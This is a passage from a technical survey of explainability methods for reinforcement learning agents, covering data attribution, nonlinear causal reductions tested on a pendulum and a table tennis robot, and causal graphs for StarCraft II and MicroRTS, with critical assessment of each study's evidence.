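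This is about as precise as an explanation from training data can get, but it has limits. The full-task edit affected 75,614 of 344,627 updates, and Irfan and colleagues did not test removing the same number of ordinary updates, so part of the collapse may come from losing so much data. Many decisions in the full task were also near ties, which a small change can reverse. Each stage was trained only once. The method also works only with a table of values, because in a network, removing episode 435 would change the values of thousands of other states too.

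### When the agent's behaviour produces the later data

A fixed log also leaves out how an experience changes the data the agent collects later. An agent that had stayed on the road in episode 435 would have driven differently in episode 436. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, therefore distinguishes two ways to measure an experience's effect. We can remove the experience and replay the later data unchanged, or remove it and let the changed agent collect new data. The two methods can even give opposite answers, as an invented example shows.

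An agent can play three slot machines. Machine A pays 20 or 0 with equal probability, B always pays 8, and C always pays 0. The agent starts with estimates of 9 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C. It always plays the machine with the highest estimate, then moves that estimate halfway towards the payout. After two rounds, it has to stay with the machine it rates highest. In round 1 it plays A and gets 0. Did learning from this bad luck help or hurt the agent?

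| | Round 2 | Final estimates (A, B, C) | Final choice | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns from round 1 | Plays C, gets 0 | 4.5, 6, 3.5 | B | 8 |
| Round 1 removed, round 2 replayed | C pays 0 again | 9, 6, 3.5 | A | 10 |
| Round 1 removed, round 2 played anew | Plays A, gets 20 or 0 | 14.5, 6, 7 or 4.5, 6, 7 | A or C | 5 |

According to the replay, the experience left the agent worse off by 2. If the agent collects new data instead, the experience leaves it better off by 3, because the bad luck with A led it to try C and learn that C is worthless. In the replay, the agent learns this even without the experience.

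Rege proves that the two effects can have opposite signs even with two options and two rounds. A second theorem shows that someone who knew the result of replaying every possible later log, and how likely each log originally was, still could not in general work out the effect with new data, because this information doesn't show how the data would change if the agent changed. They could work it out if the agent influences later data only through its actions, with known probabilities, and the original data cover everything the changed agent might encounter. This coverage condition is another form of the overlap requirement from the grass-sand maze. The two effects are nearly equal if the learning steps are small and no action's probability gets close to 0 or 1. An agent that always takes its highest-valued action does not meet the condition on probabilities.

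An analyst with a simulator could retrain the agent on new data instead of relying on the theory, once with the experience and once without it. But the effect of one experience is usually small compared with the variation between runs. If a habit appears in 50 per cent of runs with the experience and 55 per cent without it, detecting the difference reliably takes about 1,600 runs of each kind.

### Estimating the influence of single experiences

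Researchers therefore estimate influence from gradients. Hu and colleagues work with PPO, which alternates between collecting a batch of experiences and learning from it. They limit the question to a single round, since the data are fixed within a round. The influence of record $z_i$ on a quantity $f$ is

$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla_\theta f(\theta_j)\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_j, z_i)$$

where the sum runs over the learning steps $j$ that use the record, and $\mathcal{L}$ is what PPO tries to increase. This is the same kind of dot product that measured the spillover between states. If both gradients point the same way, learning from the record also increases $f$. For $f$, they use either the log-probability of a particular action or a stand-in for the return.

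One study followed how an agent in a simulated motorway learned to slow down behind another car. At first, the most influential records were those in which slowing down had gone well or another action had gone badly, whatever the traffic situation. Later, they came mainly from situations in which the agent was also close behind a car. Near the end of training, the influence scores were mostly noise. The habit apparently began as a general preference for slowing down and only later became a response to traffic.

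Hu and colleagues checked their scores in several ways:

- In FrozenLake, a small grid with holes in the ice, they looked at the records with the most harmful scores. PPO estimates how much better each action was than the agent's usual play from that state, and many simulated runs from the same state showed that these estimates were often badly wrong for the harmful records, sometimes with the wrong sign.
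- They removed the records with negative scores and repeated the round from the same starting weights. The return consistently improved, over three random seeds.
- They removed a similar share of records at random, which made training worse than usual. The improvement therefore didn't come from having less data.

Training with the filter applied in every round matched the best performance of ordinary training in fewer rounds, with savings of 20 to 67 per cent on Hu and colleagues' measures. These checks are good evidence that the scores pick out harmful groups of records, but weaker evidence about any single record. Removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some, probably because the influences of different records do not add up. The retraining check also measured the return, so it does not directly support the account of how the agent learned to slow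 down. Hu and colleagues say that their scores lack a clear counterfactual meaning.

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares several authors with the earlier study, defines a record's influence as how removing it would change the agent several rounds later, including the data the agent collects. It estimates this by tracking the small change in the weights through all later updates. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, some records that helped stabilise the craft looked harmful within their own round but were beneficial in the long run.

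To test the estimates, Liu and colleagues removed sets of records from the training of two simulated walking robots, retrained with newly collected data, and compared the predicted effects with the observed ones. The rank correlations were 0.19 and 0.22, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for a method that ignores later rounds. This is an improvement, but if the effects are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.2 means the estimates rank two random sets correctly only about 57 per cent of the time. Some of the shortfall may come from noise in the retraining, which no estimate could predict.

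Leaving out the effect on later data made almost no difference to these correlations. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect is often small, and use the simpler version to filter data. But the test covered only two consecutive rounds, so the changed agent had only one chance to collect different data. They acknowledge that the effect may be larger elsewhere. It also has many more chances to build up over a full training run.

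## Robot table tennis: a small causal model learned from perturbed actions

The hardest test in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain RL Policies* (Kekić, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) is a simulated robot arm that returns a table tennis ball. Eight air-driven artificial muscles move the arm's four joints, and each action changes the desired pressure in all eight muscles. The policy selects about 95 actions before the racket reaches the ball, and then receives a single reward. The pressure changes, joint angles and speeds, muscle pressures, and the ball's position and velocity add up to about 30 numbers per step and nearly 3,000 per attempt.

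It is unclear which part of such an episode an explanation should be about, because a swing doesn't divide into parts the way a Sokoban plan divides into squares and pushes. Changing a single action may also make little difference, because the policy can correct for it at the next step. Kekić and colleagues therefore let a program learn the unit of explanation. The program learns to compress a whole episode into one number that should account for the return, using episodes in which the researchers disturbed the robot's actions.

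### A summary that survives interventions

An example from physics in Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve (2023), *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, which introduced the linear version of the method, shows what a good compression looks like. Springs connect several masses, and outside forces push them around. Predicting the path of each mass takes a simulation of the whole system. But if we only want the horizontal speed of the centre of mass at the end, then

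$$v_{\text{end}} = v_{\text{start}} + \frac{1}{M}\sum_t \sum_k F_{k,t}\,\Delta t$$

where $M$ is the total mass and $F_{k,t}$ the horizontal outside force on mass $k$ at time $t$. The springs drop out because they pull equally hard in both directions. Two sets of pushes with the same sum have the same effect on the final speed, whichever masses they act on, so the sum is a complete summary for this purpose.

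The general requirement is a probabilistic version of the interventional consistency from the background section. Let $P_L^{(i)}$ be the distribution of the detailed variables $X$ under intervention $i$, and $P_H^{(j)}$ the distribution of the high-level variables $Z$ under high-level intervention $j$. A map $\tau$ from detailed to high-level values is an exact transformation if there is a map $\omega$ between the interventions such that

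$$\tau_\#\big[P_L^{(i)}(X)\big] = P_H^{(\omega(i))}(Z) \quad \text{for every intervention } i$$

Both maps must also reach every value or intervention of the simple model. The symbol $\tau_\#$ means that we draw many episodes from the detailed model and summarise each one with $\tau$. The resulting distribution must equal the one the simple model predicts for the translated intervention.

A summary can be exact without being useful. A map that sends every episode to the number 0 is exact, since a model with one constant value predicts its output perfectly. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017), which introduced exact transformations, acknowledges that it gives no criterion for choosing among them. Targeted Causal Reduction narrows the choice by fixing one high-level variable, the target $Y$, in advance. Here $Y$ is the return, and the other high-level variable has to explain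 how it changes.

### Learning from shifted actions

The nonlinear version of the method, nTCR, works as follows.

1. The policy chooses an action $A_t$, and the program adds a random shift $\delta A_t$ before the robot carries it out. The policy then reacts to whatever happens next.
2. The states, actions and rewards of the whole episode are the variables of the detailed model.
3. The program learns a map $\tau_1$ from the states and actions to a single number $Z$, the high-level cause. It also learns a map $\omega_1$ from all the shifts in an episode to a single shift of $Z$.
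4. The simple model has only two equations, with normally distributed noise $W_0$ and $W_1$:

$$Z = W_1 + \omega_1(\delta A) \qquad Y = \alpha Z + \beta + W_0$$

5. Training penalises disagreement between the two models:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = \mathbb{E}_{i}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat P_\tau^{(i)}(Y,Z)\,\big\|\,P_H^{(\omega(i))}(Y,Z)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero if they are the same. Estimating it requires a distribution for each intervention, so the researchers repeat each series of shifts in 100 episodes. The loss has two parts. One is small if $Z$ moves as $\omega_1$ predicts, and the other is small if $Y$ follows from $Z$ by the same rule whatever the shifts were. Because the loss is an average over interventions, it can be low even if errors on rare interventions are large.

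Shifts suit this task better than setting each action to a fixed value. If the analyst set every action, the policy would have no influence on the episode. Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve add that setting many variables at once causes later interventions to mask the effects of earlier ones.

In practice, the loss compares only means, variances and covariances, so a flexible $\tau_1$ can score well even if it gives $Z$ a distribution with several peaks. The researchers therefore add a penalty on the distance between the distribution of $Z$ and a normal distribution. In tests with artificial data, this helped mainly when the shifts were small compared with the natural noise.

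### Two maps with different meanings

It is easy to confuse $\tau_1$ with $\omega_1$. In this invented example, an episode has two actions, and the policy partly reverses its first action with its second:

$$A_1 = U_1 + i_1 \qquad A_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}A_1 + U_2 + i_2 \qquad Y = A_1 + 2A_2 + U_0$$

The $U$ terms are normally distributed noise and the $i$ terms are the analyst's shifts. Substituting the second equation into the third gives $Y = 2(U_2 + i_2) + U_0$. The exact solution is therefore

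$$Z = A_1 + 2A_2 \qquad \omega_1 = 2\,i_2$$

The first action has a weight of 1 in $\tau_1$ and 0 in $\omega_1$. Increasing it would not raise the return, as $\tau_1$ alone might suggest, because the policy would cancel the increase one step later. The analyst therefore needs $\omega_1$ to predict the effect of perturbing an action, and can use $\tau_1$ to recognise an episode that is going well.

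### When there is only one answer

Kekić and colleagues prove two results about nTCR. The first is that if a transformation of the kind described is exact for shifts of every size on every cause variable (here, each state and action), it is the only one, apart from rescaling $Z$ or adding a constant to it. The proof assumes that each cause variable is a function of the others plus its own noise and shift, $X = f(X) + U + i$, and that this noise is independent of the noise in the rewards. It also assumes that the noise in the cause variables has a probability density whose Fourier transform is never zero, which is true of the normal distribution, and that $Z$ has some effect on $Y$.

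The proof is short. Suppose two different maps were both exact, and let $d(u)$ be the difference between their values of $Z$ in an episode with noise $u$, after matching their scales and constants. Both must predict the same average return under every shift, so

$$\int p(u-i)\,d(u)\,du = 0 \quad \text{for all } i$$

where $p$ is the density of the noise. The shifts slide the noise over the whole space of possible episodes, and the average difference is zero wherever it goes. Given the condition on the Fourier transform, this is possible only if $d$ is zero everywhere.

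The second result is that an exact transformation exists if all the noise is jointly normal and the return depends on the causes only through a weighted sum of their noise and shifts, $Y = b\cdot(U+i) + \text{noise}$. The solution is then $Z = b\cdot(X - f(X))$ and $\omega_1 = b\cdot i$. Here $Z$ is the weighted sum of how far each state and action deviated from what the rest of the episode would have produced.

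The researchers checked these results on ten random artificial models, each with nine causes and one target, built to satisfy the assumptions. The program found the correct maps using about 10 billion samples per model.

A table tennis robot breaks most of these assumptions:

- The return is not linear in the shifts. A slightly larger shift can turn a hit into a miss, and the reward then switches from a score for where the ball landed to a penalty for how far away the racket was.
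- Many variables have no noise of their own, because the simulator computes each joint angle from the previous state and the muscle pressures.
- The researchers shift only the actions, whereas the uniqueness result needs shifts on the states too.

The first problem means that an exact summary probably doesn't exist, and the other two mean that there may be more than one very good summary.

### Maps that people can read

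A neural network could serve as $\tau_1$, as it did in the artificial tests, but it would only replace one unreadable function with another. For the two control tasks, the researchers use a sum of bell-shaped curves:

$$\tau_1(X) = \sum_{j}\sum_{t}\sum_{k} w_{j,t,k}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{(X^j_t-\mu_{j,k})^2}{2\sigma_j^2}\right)$$

Here $X^j_t$ is the value of variable $j$ at step $t$, and the centres $\mu_{j,k}$ are evenly spaced over the variable's range. Only the weights $w$ are learned. Each variable has its own heatmap, with time on one axis and the variable's value on the other, and the colour shows how much that value at that time adds to $Z$. The curves can represent a middle range of joint angles at step 80 as good and both extremes as bad, whereas a linear map could represent only whether a larger angle is good or bad on average.

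But the contributions are summed, so the map can't represent how the right value of one variable depends on another. This matters in table tennis, where the right racket height depends on the height of the ball. If $x$ is the height of the racket and $y$ that of the ball, the squared miss distance is $x^2 + y^2 - 2xy$, and no sum of separate functions of $x$ and $y$ can reproduce the last term. The map can show where the racket usually is in good episodes and which balls are usually hard, but it can't directly show that the racket failed to meet the ball.

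### A pendulum with a better side

The simpler of the two tasks is to swing a pendulum upright and keep it there. The motor is too weak to lift it directly, so the agent has to build up momentum. An episode lasts 200 steps. At each step, the agent loses the square of the pendulum's angle $\theta$ from upright, plus a tenth of the square of the angular velocity $\dot\theta$ and a thousandth of the square of the torque. The researchers trained two policies with PPO. For each policy, they collected 100,000 series of shifts with 100 episodes per series, or 10 million episodes. They shifted the torque during the first 75 steps and used the reward from the last 125 as the target.

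The split in time matters because the reward is a sum of separate functions of angle, velocity and torque, which is exactly the form that the bell-shaped curves can represent. If the causes and the target covered the same steps, the program could simply recompute the return as $Z$, and the analyst would learn nothing from the near-perfect agreement between the two models.

For Policy A, the heatmaps showed that pendulums that start on the right and swing clockwise do better than those that start on the left and swing anticlockwise. Kekić and colleagues confirmed this by comparing average rewards, which were −28.01 for starts on the right and −30.38 for starts on the left, each with a standard error of 0.04. The task is symmetric and the starting angle is random, so the difference must come from the policy. Linear TCR did not reveal this pattern.

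The comparison of averages is convincing by itself and doesn't depend on the shifts or the learned model. nTCR's contribution was the idea of making this comparison. That is useful because finding the right hypothesis was also the laborious part of the gridworld experiments. However, an analyst who knew that the task was symmetric might have thought of comparing the two sides anyway.

For Policy B, the important map was $\omega_1$, which suggested that more negative torque would raise the return, especially towards the end. Judging from the recorded episodes, this is likely because the policy often fails to hold the pendulum upright. It lets the pendulum tip over in the positive direction and then drives it through a full turn to get it back up. More negative torque at the top would counteract the tipping. Linear TCR also found this pattern.

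This check supports the diagnosis, but the researchers did not report adding negative torque to Policy B and measuring whether the return improved, a test that would take minutes in a simulator. The shifts they had already made are weak evidence about whether this repair would work. If the shifts at different steps are independent, their average over 20 steps has a standard deviation only 0.22 times that of a single shift. A steady push of one single-shift standard deviation for 20 steps would then be about 4.5 standard deviations from the mean of that average, so the data contain hardly any examples of it.

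### Swinging too early

In the table tennis task, a ball gun launches balls and the robot tries to return them to a target on the other side of the table. The researchers again collected 10 million episodes, which took about 3,400 hours of processor time. They trained one policy and report three main patterns:

- In good episodes, the main swinging joint moves back before the ball arrives and forward as it arrives. In bad ones, it moves forward too early.
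- Balls that travel further towards the outer edge of the table are harder to return.
- So are balls that bounce closer to the net.

To check the patterns in the ball's path, they plotted where 400 missed balls had passed the racket. More went past the top than the bottom, and more passed on the side towards the outer edge. This fits the second pattern well. It supports the third only indirectly, because the plot shows the ball's position relative to the racket and not where it bounced. A direct test would aim the simulated ball gun at chosen spots and count the misses. To test the early swing, one could delay the policy's actions by a few steps and see whether it hits more balls.

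The way the researchers prepared the data may also have revealed the outcome to the model. The method needs episodes of equal length, but an episode ends at around step 95 if the robot hits the ball and at around step 130 if it misses, so the researchers filled the remaining steps up to 150 with zeros. At step 110, the recorded ball position is therefore zero after a hit and usually not after a miss. If $\tau_1$ covers those steps, it can encode whether the robot hit the ball, which is a consequence of the swing and not a cause of the success. The patterns from before contact may still be right, and the missed balls are separate evidence, but a low loss would be a poor measure of how well the earlier movements explain the return. Cutting every episode off shortly before contact would remove the problem.

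### What shifting the actions leaves out

Randomly shifting the robot's actions is the method's main advantage over fitting causal graphs to recordings of unperturbed play. But the shifts randomise only the actions, so the claims about the ball depend on how balls happen to vary. Balls that bounce near the net may also be slower or higher when they reach the robot, and either of these, rather than where the ball bounced, could make them hard to return.

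Kekić and colleagues describe the shifts as small, but those in the pendulum task seem more likely to be too large than to reveal only how the policy responds to tiny corrections. Their plots show torques between −2 and 2 but shifts of up to about 7.6 in either direction. The largest of several million normally distributed numbers is usually a little over five standard deviations from the mean, so a typical shift was probably around 1.4, or 70 per cent of the largest torque. They chose this strength because performance began to suffer at about that level. The explanation therefore describes a heavily disturbed policy, which may fail in ways that the undisturbed policy does not.

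The model also has only one cause, $Z$. If the robot misses some balls because it swings early and others because they are out of reach, both failures lower $Z$, and the model cannot represent them as separate mechanisms. Linear TCR allows several causes. The researchers say that nTCR could too in principle, but it would need an additional penalty to keep the causes distinct.

The method's most basic limit is that it explains what a policy's actions lead to, not why the network chose them. According to its abstract, the published version, *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, explains the "global behavior" of policies in terms of why they fail or succeed. An analyst can find out why the network chose its actions only by changing what it observes or, as in the maze and Sokoban studies, its activations. Applied to Pong, nTCR might find that points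 depend on the paddle's height when the ball arrives, but it would not reveal that the agent was using the opponent's paddle to choose that height.

### Can a flexible map fit anything?

Any attempt to match a network with a simple causal model faces a more general objection. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the same task if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated.

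Their theorem is about activation patching. The analyst translates a layer's activations into new coordinates with an invertible map, swaps the coordinates that supposedly carry a variable with those from another run, and translates the result back. The theorem has five assumptions:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs;
- no layer loses any information about the input;
- in every layer, some pattern of activations produces each possible output;
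- the steps of the algorithm fit the order of the network's layers;
- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, some map gives every swap exactly the effect the algorithm predicts. Roughly, each pattern of activations identifies its input, so the map can work like a huge lookup table that sends each swapped combination to a pattern with the required output. The swaps then succeed whether or not the network computes anything like the algorithm's variables.

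Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used a task in which a language model reads about one person giving something to another and has to name the recipient. With flexible maps, they matched a simple algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only once the language models had been trained. But the flexible maps did badly on test sentences with names that had not been used to learn the maps, which suggests that they had partly memorised the names.

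The uniqueness result protects nTCR from this objection for the class of models that satisfies its assumptions, because a second exact map would have to be a rescaled copy of the first. Two features of the method also help outside that class. First, the researchers fix the shifts beforehand and the simulator determines the return, so the learned maps can't influence either. In the patching experiments, by contrast, the learned map determines what each intervention does to the network, so a flexible map can yield interventions that produce the right answer. Second, the simple model is always the same pair of linear equations, which rules out matching the robot to an arbitrary algorithm.

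What remains open is whether $Z$ has the right ingredients, and here the uniqueness result gives little protection because the robot and the pendulum break its assumptions. In the pendulum, the angle at one step is essentially the previous angle plus the velocity times the length $h$ of a step. Except where the angle wraps round, the expression

$$c\,(\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t - h\,\dot\theta_{t+1})$$

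is therefore close to zero in every episode, whatever the value of $c$. Adding it to $\tau_1$ barely changes $Z$ or the loss, but it changes the colours in the heatmaps for angle and velocity. Independent shifts of the angle and the velocity would expose the difference, but shifts of the torque do not. The researchers themselves conjecture that if the shifts leave out part of the possible range, infinitely many maps can bring the consistency loss to zero.

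The choice between these maps depends on the bell-shaped curves, the penalty for unusual distributions and a training setting that favours small weights. These are assumptions about what a good explanation looks like, and Sutter and colleagues argue that causal abstraction is empty without assumptions of this kind. Analysts can test how much the maps depend on them by learning the maps several times, from different halves of the data and with different settings, and trusting only the patterns that recur. They could also randomly reassign the returns among the series of shifts and learn the maps again. If the new heatmaps look just as orderly, the order in the originals is not evidence of a cause. A third test, similar to the one with unfamiliar names, would be to learn the maps from independent shifts and then predict the return under steady pushes. This would also test the suggested repair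 for Policy B.

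## StarCraft II and MicroRTS: causal graphs made for human readers

Strategy game players already have names for most of what matters in the games, such as workers, barracks and soldiers. Researchers have used these names as the nodes of causal graphs and generated explanations of an agent's actions from the arrows between them. The graphs are easy to read, but it is harder to tell whether they describe the agent, the game, or only the matches a program learned them from.

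### A graph with an action on every arrow

In StarCraft II, a player gathers resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a reduced version of the game with nine state variables and four actions. The agent can build supply depots (which allow a larger army), build barracks, train soldiers called marines, or attack.

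Their action influence model is a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action. For example, the size of the army $A_n$ depends on the number of supply depots $S$ and barracks $B$, but only when the agent trains marines ($A_m$):

$$A_n \leftarrow F_{A_n,A_m}(S,B)$$

The researchers draw the causal graph's arrows by hand. The arrows end at the variables that bring reward, which are the numbers of enemy units and buildings destroyed. A program then learns the equations by regression while the agent trains, and each experience updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

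To answer "Why did you build a supply depot?", the program follows the arrows from that action to the reward. More depots lead to a larger army, which leads to more destruction. To keep the answer short, the program names only the first variable in the chain and those at the end.

Answering a "why not" question requires a comparison. In the published example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 depot, 2 barracks and an army of 22. It builds a depot, and someone asks why it did not build barracks instead.

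1. The program finds the chain for the depot and the chain for barracks.
2. It works out a state in which barracks would have been the better choice. This is the same state, but with 3 depots.
3. It keeps only what differs between the two cases, here 1 depot and 3.
4. It fills in a template. The answer is that building a depot is more desirable, to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

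The final sentence leaves out the most useful part of this comparison, which is that the agent has 1 depot and would need 3. It is also unclear how the program gets 3. The formal definition keeps the variables that come before the barracks at their current values and simulates only those that come after it, which would leave the number of depots at 1. Madumal and colleagues say elsewhere that the example needs the best value of $S$ at that moment, so the program presumably uses that value.

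### Predicting the agent's next move

Madumal and colleagues tested the explanations on 120 people in four equal groups. Everyone watched five clips of the agent playing. Three groups could also ask "why" and "why not" questions, and each of these groups got a different kind of answer. Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action, scoring 2 points for a correct prediction, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

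| Explanation | Average score out of 16 | p-value against no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.53 | – |
| Which variable the action is likely to increase | 8.97 | 0.93 |
| Causal graph | 10.90 | 0.006 |
| More detailed causal graph | 10.20 | 0.097 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people without explanations had learned almost nothing that helped them predict. People given explanations from the causal graph did better than both that group and people given answers that named a single variable. They rated the causal graph's explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the single-variable answers, but not significantly better for understanding. Trust in the agent did not differ significantly between the groups.

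However, the graph mostly contains rules of the game, such as that marines need barracks. People may have predicted better because they had learned how StarCraft works. A fifth group given the same rules on paper, with no mention of the agent, would have shown how much of the improvement came from learning the game.

The researchers also used the model to predict the agent's actions. The share of correct predictions is a common measure of fidelity, or how closely a simplified model matches the agent. With linear equations, this share was 94.7 per cent in StarCraft II but only 56.9 per cent for a two-legged walking robot, whose continuous actions the model handled poorly. The StarCraft figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent took its most common action. If the agent took one action 90 per cent of the time, always guessing that action would have scored nearly as well.

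### Good reasons and the agent's reasons

A follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that the structural equations model the environment and not the policy. They therefore explain why an action would be good, which may not be why the agent chose it. An agent could build depots out of a habit unrelated to army size, and the graph would still produce the same explanation.

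The proposed remedy is to train a small decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree shows which variables predict the agent's choice, and a second network predicts which later action the current one makes possible. An explanation might be that the agent trains marines because it has fewer than 18 units and training them makes a later attack possible. The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the structural equations did in all six test environments, although the improvement for a simulated lunar lander was less than one percentage point.

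In a study with 90 people, each person saw all three kinds of explanation, each in a different scenario. These are the shares of correct predictions:

| Scenario | No explanation | Causal graph only | With tree and later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight an opponent | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The causal graph alone was significantly better than no explanation only in the first scenario, but that test treated all 120 answers as independent, although each person gave four. A test using one score per person gave a p-value of 0.056. The new explanations did better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but were significantly better than the old ones only in the third.

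The method can hide shortcuts because, before showing an explanation, it removes every variable in the decision tree that is not on the hand-drawn causal chain for the action. In one example, the tree used the army's size and the number of barracks, but the final explanation mentioned only the army. The filter is meant to remove irrelevant variables, but a shortcut may rely on a variable that people consider irrelevant. In Pong, nobody had filtered out the opponent's paddle, so the decision tree showed that the agent depended on it.

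### Letting the data draw the arrows

Someone who draws the graph by hand can only include what they already believe about the game. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, learn the arrows from recorded play instead. The possible causes are the current state variables and the action, and the possible effects are the variables one step later. Because causes come first in time, the direction of each arrow is known. For each pair, a statistical test checks whether the possible cause still helps to predict the effect once all the other current variables are known:

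$$u_i \to v_j \quad\text{if}\quad u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

where $u_{-i}$ stands for all current variables except $u_i$, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". Holding the others fixed removes correlations that come from shared history or from the policy. Yu and colleagues prove that this finds the right arrows if the variables at the next step arise independently of each other given the current ones, and if no real influence happens to be statistically invisible.

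An agent that always acts the same way in the same state violates the second condition. Its action can't vary once all the state variables are fixed, so the test would detect no effect of the action on anything. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by adding noise to the trained lunar lander agent's actions when they collected 150,000 samples.

The original action influence model needs separate equations for each action, which is impossible when an engine can take any throttle setting. Yu and colleagues use one network per effect $v_j$. It turns the action into a vector $q^j$ and gives each cause $s_i$, which has its own learned vector $k_i$, the weight

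$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q^j)}{1+\sum_{i'}\exp(k_{i'}\cdot q^j)}$$

Since the weights depend on the action, the arrows can differ between throttle settings. To explain an action, the program simulates the next few steps, keeps the arrows with large weights and shows the paths that lead to reward. For the lander, the engines change the speeds, which change the angle and the distance to the landing site.

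In an artificial environment with a known graph, the method identified 99.3 per cent of the dependencies correctly, compared with 90.0 per cent using the weights alone. In StarCraft II, without the independence tests, the network attributed the number of supply depots mainly to elapsed time, because the agent kept building more as the game went on. Adding the tests removed the arrow from time to supply depots.

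The graphs can also miss real causes. In the StarCraft graph, the number of workers had no effect on money, although workers collect the minerals that pay for everything. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the agent having tried building more workers too seldom, so the data lacked overlap. In the lunar lander, the program found no causes for whether the craft comes to rest. They again say that the policy gave too little opportunity to discover them, but also conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration for the agent. That doesn't follow, because an agent that pursued an outcome with complete consistency would also produce data in which the causes of that outcome couldn't be detected.

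Yu and colleagues can also use the same model to help train the agent, with results close to those of ordinary dense models. They argue that this makes the explanations more faithful. The model does then influence what the agent learns, but the policy is still a separate network and need not rely on the same variables as the model.

### CausalXRL: 6,912 numbers reduced to unit counts

MicroRTS is a simpler strategy game made for research. Two players build bases, barracks, workers and three kinds of soldier (Light, Heavy and Ranged) on a map of 16 by 16 squares. Each observation contains 6,912 numbers, with 27 features per square, including the unit's type, health and current action.

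Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue in *CausalXRL* that tying arrows to actions is unhelpful in such a game, because anyone watching can see that attacking units damage the enemy's base, which is all they can do. Their graph is meant to show strategy, so its nodes are the numbers of units of each type on each side. Experts chose these quantities as the relevant ones, and the program learns the arrows.

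1. Trained agents play many games. The program turns each state into unit counts and stores an entry whenever the counts change. It also records the elapsed time.
2. For every ordered pair of counts, such as blue Ranged and red Heavy, it trains a model to predict the change in the second from the level of the first and of the other counts. The model is a sum of many small regression trees (Bayesian additive regression trees, or BART), and it yields a range of plausible predictions instead of a single one.
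3. The program asks for two predictions that differ only in the first count. One sets it to its average, and the other sets it one standard deviation higher. With $x$ for the other counts, the estimated effect is

$$\tau = f(1,x) - f(0,x)$$

4. It draws an arrow if the middle 95 per cent of the estimates lie entirely above or entirely below zero.

The global graph summarises all the games and shows only which arrows exist. A local model applies the same trees to one state and gives each arrow a strength. In one example, the blue agent is building barracks while the red opponent produces a Heavy unit. The local model has arrows from blue barracks to more blue Ranged units, and from those to fewer red Heavy units. In the game that followed, a blue Ranged unit did destroy a red Heavy one.

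### What the n-squared cost saves

Zhang and colleagues put the complexity of their method at order $n^2$, where $n$ is the number of variables, because it trains one model per ordered pair. For methods based on independence tests, they give a worst case of order $n^{k+2}$, where $k$ is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has in the true graph. Such a method may search for a set of other variables that makes a pair independent, and each of the roughly $n^2$ pairs can have roughly $n^k$ sets to try. With $n = 14$ and $k = 3$, these formulas give about 538,000 tests, compared with 196 models.

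The comparison overstates the difference because it counts models on one side and tests on the other, and a model may take much longer than a test. More importantly, Yu and colleagues test each pair once, with everything else held fixed, instead of searching through sets. Their stated computational complexity is of order $n^3 N\log N$ for $N$ samples, which includes the work of each test and has no $k$ in the exponent.

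In a small version of MicroRTS with 14 variables, CausalXRL built the graph in 0.5 seconds. Two standard algorithms that use independence tests, PC and FCI, took 20.9 and 7.4 seconds respectively. The CausalXRL figure may leave out the time spent training the BART models, because half a second for 182 pairs is under 3 milliseconds per model, which seems very fast for training. In any case, a 20-second wait matters little to an analyst who plans to study the graph for an hour.

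### Fidelity figures and eight experts

To measure fidelity, Zhang and colleagues added the agent's action to the graph as a variable and predicted it from its direct causes. They compared this with a linear model and a decision tree that predicted the action from the state without a graph.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
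| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did best in three of the four environments, but the graph may not be the reason. Its predictions came from BART models, which are usually more accurate than a single tree, and the evaluation included no BART models that ignored the graph. The models also received variables that the graph did not identify as causes, so they could have predicted well even if the graph had the causes wrong. The test covered only moments for which the graph contained a cause of the action. The graphs tested used the original state features, so the results are weak evidence about the graph of unit counts that people see.

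A model could predict an agent's actions perfectly and still be wrong about their causes. In ordinary Pong, a model that assumes the agent moves its paddle towards the ball would have high fidelity even if the agent actually follows the opponent's paddle.

Eight experienced strategy game players tried CausalXRL in MicroRTS. All eight correctly answered a question about what would happen next when they could see the local model, but four did when they could instead look through earlier states and see how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Zhang and colleagues rightly call this exploratory, since the whole difference comes from four people. If the two displays were equally useful, all four would still do better with the same one about one time in eight. One of the published questions, about which type of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more Heavy units, also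 comes close to asking people to read an arrow off the graph.

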